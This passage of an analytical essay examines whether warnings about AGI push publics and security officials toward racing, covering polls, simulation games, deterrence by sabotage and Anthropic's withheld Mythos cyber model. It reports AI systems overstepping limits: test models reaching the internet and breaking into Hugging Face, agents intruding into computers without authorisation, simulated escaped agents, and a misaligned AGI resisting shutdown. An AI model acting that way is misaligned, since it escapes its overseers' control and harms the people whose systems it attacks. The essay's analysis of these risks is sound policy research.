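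Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't check any of them.

The method also measures only relative appeal. Respondents must always choose a least compelling message, so a theme can come last even if every message motivates people. Each theme has three messages, so a single clumsy sentence can lower its average, as happened with mental health. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

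Trippenbach and his co-authors work for a campaign agency and two organisations that want more public engagement with AI risk, and they argue for mobilising people around everyday concerns. Their interests don't obviously bias the ranking, since a campaigner gains nothing from messages that don't work, but those interests do explain what they chose to test. All 18 messages were about harms from AI, and none had competition with China as its theme, so the results can't show whether "we must get there first" would have beaten them all.

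If existential risk leaves most people unmoved, warnings about it probably don't prompt many of them to try to build AGI either. The friend in Karnofsky's story was unusually easy to excite. But a race needs only a few determined founders and officials, and a test of average appeal would miss them.

### Polls that set caution against rivalry

Pollsters who ask Americans directly whether they want to win an AI race get very different answers. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, 72% of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and some 37% rated it 10. The results were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader.

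RAND's survey questions don't fully support its conclusion that the public agrees with the Trump administration that AI is a contest the country must win. Neither question mentioned safety, money or anything else that respondents might have to give up for leadership, so they could call it important without weighing it against anything.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but even with the warning about China, more of them chose it than rejected it.

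These results are compatible. In March 2025 Change Research asked 2,299 voters about both goals in one survey. A majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Like Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, many voters want to be careful and to stay ahead, and a survey can show which matters more to them only by making them choose.

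The choice still leaves a "lead in AI" undefined, which is its most important omission when it comes to warnings about AGI. The term could mean anything from better chatbots to a decisive strategic advantage, and voters who would give up some export earnings for safety might think differently about giving up military superiority. A warning that AGI could overpower humanity changes what people think the lead is worth, but Swartz doesn't report testing how voters would choose after hearing one.

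The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much survey answers depend on the alternatives offered. The institute, which polls Americans on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. When it asked whether to ban local data centres or allow them without any rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety and security requirements, support for the same ban fell to 38%. Support for government oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions. The highest figure came from a question in which the only alternative was no regulation.

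The institute's most dramatic findings came from agree-or-disagree statements. Some 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The off-switch statement mentioned no drawback, and far fewer people would probably agree if it added that a rival might build the system first. Agreement with the second statement suggests that most voters understand the claim about control when someone spells it out. But about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans also wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries.

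A sponsor can get a convenient headline by choosing the question, without falsifying anything. RAND asked about leadership and reported that the public wants to lead. The AI Policy Institute asked about safeguards and reported a "safety majority". Both may be right about what they asked, so it helps to check whether the question mentions a trade-off before looking at the percentage.

People can respond very differently to the same wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40% agreed. The groups differ in age, education and much else, and they answered a year apart, so nobody can say which difference mattered. Agreeing that preventing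 extinction should be a priority also doesn't show how a person would want to prevent it.

Some surveys treat the dangers of racing and of losing as separate risks. In the questionnaire from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents rate how likely it is that an AI arms race between the United States and China will lead to direct military conflict, and that some country will gain a strategic advantage in AI that favours authoritarianism. They also rate how serious "losing an AI race" would be for society. Someone who gives high ratings throughout is afraid of both racing and losing, and those ratings alone don't establish which fear should guide government policy.

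In RAND's survey, respondents who said they were more familiar with AI applications also thought American leadership was more important, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. But they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND suggests that many Americans want to lead because they see an opportunity in AI, while their fear of a Chinese lead comes from their views on China in general.

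That fits the idea that people want the prize more once they appreciate how powerful the technology is. The applications in question included ChatGPT and self-driving cars, which suggests that people can also discover AI is useful by using it, without hearing any warning. Another possible explanation is that enthusiasts are more likely both to try new tools and to want their country to excel at them.

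### Outside the United States

Most of these polls describe a race in which Americans are only one side. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

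Safety mattered most to people across the seven countries, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. The preference was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the effect there was not statistically significant.

Respondents in five countries also preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. These are also the two countries most likely to race. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's position in the competition, as they do in trade and environmental politics. The general preference for international rules was stronger, though, when the proposals concerned AI in warfare.

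Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred safety more strongly if they thought AI riskier and less predictable. Zhang and Dafoe's survey also linked fear with caution. But both findings are correlations, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to weigh safety against innovation, not against a rival's victory. Someone who chooses safety over innovation might still want to hurry if the alternative were a foreign government with a decisive advantage.

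There is less evidence on whether people outside the United States think much about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Most had probably not given much thought to who should build AGI, and people without firm opinions are especially sensitive to how a question is worded.

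### The belief that nobody measured

A warning encourages racing if it makes listeners more likely to think that their own country or company should build AGI first. To detect this effect, researchers have to show people a warning about AGI, then ask both how dangerous they think AGI is and whether they want their own country or company to build it first. None of the experiments described here did this.

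| Experiment | Warning | Measured perceived danger afterwards? | Measured perceived power afterwards? | Measured the wish to be first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | An arms race could cause a war | No | No | Yes, for military AI |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, but the article gives no result | No |
| Hou and colleagues | AI could cause a catastrophe | Yes | Only AI's ability to replace workers | No |
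| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages about different harms | No | No | No |

Suppose that a warning convinces 20 of its 100 readers that AGI is dangerous. Those 20 might all want a worldwide halt, or they might all want their own country to build it first. An experimenter who asked only whether AGI is dangerous would record the same result in both cases.

Voters in the Change Research poll of March 2025 wanted both strict rules at home and a lead over China. A warning could strengthen both wishes, and a researcher who asked only about regulation would miss the second and conclude that the warning had made people more cautious.

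Researchers have mostly asked about fear and regulation because those were the controversies at the time. Hoes and Gilardi were responding to critics who thought warnings of doom distracted people from real harms, and Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to win support for new rules. Researchers could easily add questions about who should build AGI first and whether the builder could control it.

Even a good experiment on the public would leave some doubt about how decision-makers react. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents. Those respondents are not cabinet ministers or generals, and the survey didn't ask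 them about a race. But officials tend to come from that part of society, and many have jobs that require them to consider what a rival might build.

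## What security officials hear: documents, statements and simulation games

Security officials spend much of their time comparing how many missiles, submarines or chips each side has, who is gaining, and what a rival could do with its gains. A machine that nobody controls is harder to fit into that work than a weapon that a rival might control, because there is no government behind the machine to deter or bargain with.

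Comparing countries' power can also hide a danger they share. Suppose an official scores the power of two countries, and both start at 50 (the numbers are invented). If the rival builds AGI and controls it, the rival rises to 90 and the official's country trails by 40. If an AGI escapes and ruins both countries, both fall to zero and the gap is zero. An official who looks only at the gap would rate ruin as no worse than today's balance and much better than falling behind. Few officials would defend that ranking, but an office that reports only relative strength will never produce a figure that contradicts it.

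### The half that officials can act on

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents such readers with both the danger of superintelligence and the advantage it could bring. He calls controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He is less guarded about the advantage, which he expects to be decisive both economically and militarily. Lawfare quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" is at stake.

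Aschenbrenner also gives officials much more to do about China than about misalignment. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence will be America's "most important national defense project". He thought the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. Governments know how to guard secrets, build power stations and run defence projects, but they have no comparable department for aligning a superintelligence. An official who takes the whole essay seriously may therefore still act mainly on the part about competing with China.

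A course at Aalborg University in Denmark shows how easily that half can be taught on its own. The key sections on its reading list cover the military advantage of leading, China's ability to compete, the "authoritarian peril", the value of a healthy lead for safety, and superintelligence as a matter of national security. Safety appears in the list only as a benefit of being ahead. Students then discuss whether Denmark should align itself with the United States. They aren't officials, and a course on geopolitics has good reason to choose those sections.

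*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the national-security story helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. Governments respond to threats to the nation with armed force and deterrence, which can make a threat to humanity worse. The hydrogen bomb decision fits this account well. But the objection doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about China's ability to compete, and if China can compete, describing it differently won't change that.

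Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The recommendation describes AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, but does not mention that people might be unable to control it. Congress, which could fund the race, was therefore given the claim about AGI's power without the warning. This doesn't prove that warnings inspired the recommendation. The commission's job is to study competition with China, and its members could have learned about AGI from the companies' own promises.

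### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also write for a security audience, but they keep the warning about losing control of AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They list loss of control alongside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security, and they think this loss is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems do AI research autonomously at full speed.

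They also explain why a government might do it anyway. Automated AI research is "a powerful lure" for a state that wants to overtake its rivals, since it could produce a superintelligence and a monopoly on power. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Officials who judge outcomes by relative strength would rank them this way. By contrast, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

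Hendrycks and colleagues similarly reject a voluntary moratorium that would begin when tests found dangerous capabilities such as hacking, because militaries want those capabilities. If a safety researcher published such a test result to argue for stopping, a defence ministry could therefore see it as a reason to continue.

They also reject the commission's proposal. Like Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, they think China might attack such a project rather than wait to receive American orders or find out whether the Americans had lost control.

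Their alternative is deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Their methods would escalate roughly as follows:

- Spies monitor the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, models or chips.
- Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
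- Armed forces strike those sites.
- The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are hard to hide or defend and AI companies are easy to hack. They want states to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

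The proposal suits an audience that has heard that AGI would be powerful but not that it might escape human control. Rivals have a reason to stop an AGI project whether they expect it to succeed and fear domination, or expect it to fail and fear a catastrophe, so they don't have to agree about whether anyone can control AGI. The state that wants to build AGI can trust its own engineers and still be deterred, as long as it believes its rivals' threat to stop the project.

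The threat would have to be very credible, however. Take a government that is 90% sure of control, values success at 100 and counts failure as a loss of 100. Building is worth 80 to it if nobody interferes. If sabotage would cost it 10, it should give up only when it puts the chance of sabotage above about 89%. (The numbers are invented, and a threat of war would cost far more than 10, which is why deterrence might work and also why it is dangerous.)

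Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. But they doubt it could halt progress permanently, and they worry about escalation, because if developers learned to withstand hackers and other saboteurs, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends competition as well as restraint. Its first two parts cover deterrence and keeping AI from terrorists. The third, on competitiveness, urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own chips. An official could embrace that part and neglect the inspections.

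### Would a faster race be safer?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers by scholars and policy analysts who disagree about which part of the race is dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that moving quickly toward AGI could make the world more stable. She thinks states are most likely to blunder into war during a long period before AGI, when they can't tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Once built, AGI might help leaders misread one another less often by simulating how each side would respond to a blockade or sanctions.

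Her argument depends on two conditions. The first is that governments can observe enough of each other's progress, through published tests or developers' computing power, to update their expectations. She concedes that China, or any state hoping for a temporary edge, might prefer secrecy. The second is that AGI is a tool. She defines it as "a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning", and the failures she discusses are mainly errors that people trust too much. She doesn't address a system that plans against its operators. In her account, the loss-of-control warning becomes a warning about unreliable advice, for which testing and shared procedures are reasonable remedies.

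Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives another reason for doubt, since teams in it often take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that begin by mistake, and Armstrong and colleagues with unsafe AI. Both could be right, in which case transparency would make accidental war less likely but unsafe AI more likely.

Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, thinks the speed itself is the danger. He notes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that better testing methods explain some of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also expects much faster progress than Kreps, who assumes that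 full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

James Fearon, also a political scientist, doubts that AGI would bring military dominance. It would give one nuclear power dominance over another only if it made possible an attack that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep crucial systems off any network. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. An official who accepts that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI has much less reason to race.

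Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government might attack a rival's project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Warnings about AGI's power can therefore be dangerous even when they are exaggerated.

Some later work describes the danger in terms of competition. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI's value to a country depends on the benefits left after accidents, misuse and disruption. An official can act on that while still comparing countries. The argument works best for accidents that mostly harm the country responsible, because a catastrophe that ruined everyone would leave the comparison unchanged. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,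 want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

### Officials who heard the danger

Security audiences do hear about loss of control. In March 2025 a RAND witness told American lawmakers that a misaligned AGI could act against its designers' intentions and, in an extreme case, might resist being turned off (The Washington Times, 2025). But even this warning was part of a discussion of capabilities. Before the public hearing, the lawmakers had met privately with Cyber Command and two other defence organisations.

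Some former officials have gone further and endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose title implies that the winner of a race would die with everyone else. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in the Obama White House, found its case compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. He acknowledged that his scepticism might reflect a failure of imagination, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

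So people with national security experience can still be receptive to the claim about control. But publishers print only favourable comments, and both men had left government, whereas a serving official who recommended restraint would be held responsible if a rival pulled ahead.

### Games about AGI

Since few officials describe in public how they would respond to AGI, researchers have asked people to act out responses in simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran over four years. Players explore futures in which companies and states develop advanced AI. The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world, and found that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. No team delayed deploying a system because of imminent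 safety concerns.

That last observation is striking, but none of the participant groups they list is labelled as government. The lessons also come from the facilitators' experience, and facilitators who expect races to end badly may notice and remember the games that do.

RAND's "Day After" exercises come closer to real officials. Participants play the heads of departments and agencies who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss one crisis over two turns, which takes about two hours and requires no preparation. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of simulations.

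Two Moonshots is the exercise most relevant to the question of who sees AGI as a prize worth racing for. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

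Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were prepared to bypass the government's usual procedures to carry it out.

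This is what the one-actor example would predict, but it doesn't show that beliefs about safety determined the advice. Someone who already wanted to confront China would have a reason to play down the danger. The game also opened with a Chinese programme, which had every participant thinking in terms of competition before anyone mentioned safety.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate report in the same series, describes four runs of the simulation game Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, hackers of unknown origin take over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have spread around the world.

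Before they knew who was responsible, participants discussed what they would do in each case.

| Suspected attacker | What participants thought the response would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and acting to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

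The same deaths could therefore lead to mobilisation against China or cooperation with it. Participants thought these responses were incompatible, and wanted to be much better at tracing an attack quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This suggests that officials' response to a warning may depend less on how much harm they expect than on whom they would blame for it.

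Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials or their staff, and 11 of those took part in a single run. The organisers deliberately included people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so the group was probably better informed than a typical cabinet. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Most importantly, a briefer told participants that AI agents had escaped, so nobody had to decide whether to believe it, whereas an official who hears a warning about AGI has no such confirmation.

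In exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time act as cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model that the government itself had backed. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a day-long exercise that CIGI held with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

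Simulation games are useful for finding gaps in a plan. They are much weaker evidence of what governments will do, because players risk nothing by recommending an attack or a concession. Players face no voters, allies or budget, and the designers choose which facts they learn and when. Researchers could test more fairly how officials hear a warning by giving matched groups the same intelligence about a rival, adding an account of how control of AGI might fail for half the groups, and comparing their advice.

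### Responses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of hacking skills had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete their task. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pairs this with a speech that Xi Jinping gave a day later, and treats both as signs of a new age of cyber strategy. It concludes that the United States needs to understand how to strengthen its cyber defences. That is sensible advice, but within a few sentences *Red Kraken* has turned an American company's failure to contain its own models into part of a contest with China.

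The think tank also asserts that China had declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. But as the think tank itself describes it, Xi had cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. The intention to dominate is the American analysts' interpretation, and their account is poor evidence of what Xi thinks about AGI.

When Amodei and others issued new warnings in September, President Trump declined to slow down. CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI. Both remarks fit his slogan that whoever wins AI wins. His administration had already declared that it wanted global dominance in AI, so the remarks don't show that the warnings made him keener to race.

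The president did not ignore the warnings altogether. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Better controls could make each company's systems safer, but they don't limit how fast anyone goes, so a president who wants to win the race can sign without giving anything up. In most of the race models, the danger grows with speed.

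Trump and Xi also agreed that month to start a dialogue between their governments and to set up a channel for AI incidents, something the participants in Robot Insurgency would have wanted. The channel acknowledges a shared hazard, because it makes sense only if each side can imagine an accident that the other would need to hear about.

The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement of 26 September, which The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name may reflect doubt about superintelligence, a wish to discuss more ordinary AI, or diplomatic caution. Neither name shows whether the officials who chose it regard superintelligence as a prize, a danger or a distraction.

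## Misuse warnings and loss-of-control warnings compared

Many warnings, like the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, don't specify whether the danger is misuse or loss of control, so it is hard to tell which one a listener acted on. In 2026, AI companies came closer to giving the two warnings separately. In April, Anthropic warned that people might misuse its newest model. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation.

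### Who the system obeys

Someone who warns about misuse assumes that an AI system will do what its user wants, and worries about who will use it. The listener learns of a usable capability, such as breaking into a power grid, and has a reason to get it, guard it and deny it to others. Someone who warns about loss of control may describe just as much power, but adds that the system's owner might be unable to direct it.

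People also warn that AI could enable a coup. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, and obedient AI systems could replace them. This warning implies more directly than any other that AI can be controlled, because the plot works only if the AI is loyal to the plotters.

| What the warning implies | Misuse | Loss of control | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
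| Can anyone build it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it powerful? | Yes, often for a named purpose | Yes | Yes, enough to take over a state |
| Does it obey its owner? | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, whatever the order |
| Who suffers? | Whoever the user attacks, and sometimes everyone | Everyone, including the owner | Everyone outside the ruling group |

The difference between the two warnings can change whether a country races. With the same invented numbers, the country whose rival will build AGI regardless races if it puts the loss from a catastrophe below 237.5. Suppose it puts that loss at 300, so it holds back. A misuse warning then convinces it that a hostile country with an obedient AGI would do three times as much harm as it had thought, so the loss it expects if its rival wins rises from 50 to 150. This raises the threshold for racing to 462.5, and the country races. A warning that control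 is harder whoever builds AGI would instead lower the threshold to 125, as before, and the country would still hold back.

Misuse warnings can also favour restraint. Meselson argued against American germ weapons because poorer countries would copy them. A tool that its owner can control can also be stolen and used by someone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls that in 2016 a group known as the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believed had come from America's National Security Agency. Attackers later used some of the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. A government that remembers this might decide that it is safer if nobody makes some tools, though it might instead just improve its security.

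Warnings of a coup have also encouraged competition. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so they started another laboratory. But only a few people can belong to the ruling group, so most legislators and generals who take the warning seriously have a reason to oppose a secret national project. Katzke and Futerman use the warning to argue against such a project. Restricting access to AI in response to a misuse warning can make a coup easier, because fewer people then have the most capable systems. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that a preoccupation with keeping AI from bad actors concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies, while governments neglect making society harder to attack.

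Governments seem to find it easier to organise work against misuse than against loss of control. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks and crime, all of which involve a human culprit. The institute's work changed less than the new name implies, since it has continued to test whether AI systems act against instructions. The government was not responding to any particular warning, so the renaming is better evidence of which dangers it wanted to emphasise than of how it reacts to warnings.

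### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but declined to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

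Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, explains that the company chose to withhold Mythos even though its own policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to.

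In the Project Glasswing announcement, Anthropic wrote that the capabilities it was warning about were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Karnofsky's imaginary friend had to ignore half of a warning to reach that view, whereas Anthropic stated it at the end of its own warning.

Some critics doubted the warning. Small (2026) reports that David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", bending rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) records Sacks making the same charge six months earlier, so Mythos can hardly have prompted it. Others made the familiar charge that warnings of doom are marketing.

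Anthropic's claims also drew technical doubts. Nolan reports that the security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to search entire programs. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that Anthropic did not disclose how often the model raised false alarms. They consider Anthropic's caution sincere, but object to a private company deciding whose infrastructure to defend first.

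Outsiders with less commercial interest in the model confirmed much of the claim. The AI Security Institute tested the model, and the British government wrote in an open letter on 15 April that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had assessed before, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison also found the risks credible and the delay reasonable. Such checks make a warning more trustworthy, but the British letter could also have helped promote the model by endorsing its capabilities.

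### Who wanted it

American agencies were soon asking for the model, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products, and that the Department of Energy had reason to fear a Chinese attack on the electric grid. A second official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", then added, "They're succeeding." This official plainly thought the warning had created demand for the product. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos.

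Banks also wanted access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) describes requests from three Indian payment companies that hoped to find flaws in their own systems. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank urged the European Union to demand access, arguing that banks could not otherwise test their defences against an attacker who had the model. The central bank's president, Joachim Nagel, also wanted a level playing field among institutions, according to Retail Banker International. S&P Global found that eurozone banks still had no access by 8 May, although several of their large American competitors did.

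At an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Chinese officials feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by The Next Web.

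| Who wanted or had access | Reported purpose |
|---|---|
| American civilian agencies | Find weaknesses in the electric grid and financial system |
| European banks and central bankers | Test banks' defences and compete on equal terms |
| Indian payment companies | Find flaws in their own systems |
| A Chinese think tank | Unknown |
| The NSA | Unclear in April; offensive operations, according to reports in June |

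Nearly all of the documented demand was for defence. A bank that wants to check its own software is worried about attacks and has no plan to build AGI. The evidence of demand for offence comes mainly from the *Financial Times*, which reported in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help it use the model in offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets. Many outlets repeated the story, but it rests on unnamed sources. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, notes that nobody knows whether the engineers took part in live operations. The NSA also has its own experts, and Anthropic had briefed officials before the announcement, so the agency hardly needed a public warning to notice what the model could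 do.

The distinction between defence and offence is also less firm than it appears in the table. Anyone who knows about a software flaw can use that knowledge to attack as well as defend until the flaw is repaired and users install the repair. As of 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

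Demand for defence can also become a reason to compete when a country's companies are refused access to the technology. In a text translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC wrote that the programme completely shut out Chinese security companies, which would have to develop the technology themselves. They also expected the gap to widen. Their wish to protect Chinese hospitals and power stations led them to much the same policy as a wish to attack American ones would have.

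### How rivals and governments responded

OpenAI responded by copying Anthropic's method of release. It soon announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which, according to Schneier on Security, it also declined to release to the general public. Nolan cites earlier reporting that OpenAI was already preparing a limited release of this kind, so Anthropic may have influenced how OpenAI presented its model without changing what it was building. A Chinese commentator quoted by ChinaTalk had noticed the commercial appeal of keeping the public from using Anthropic's strongest model while telling everyone exactly how strong it was.

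In June a Chinese open-source model, GLM-5.2, impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The warning probably didn't inspire it, since only about eleven weeks had passed, which is little time to plan, train and release a new model.

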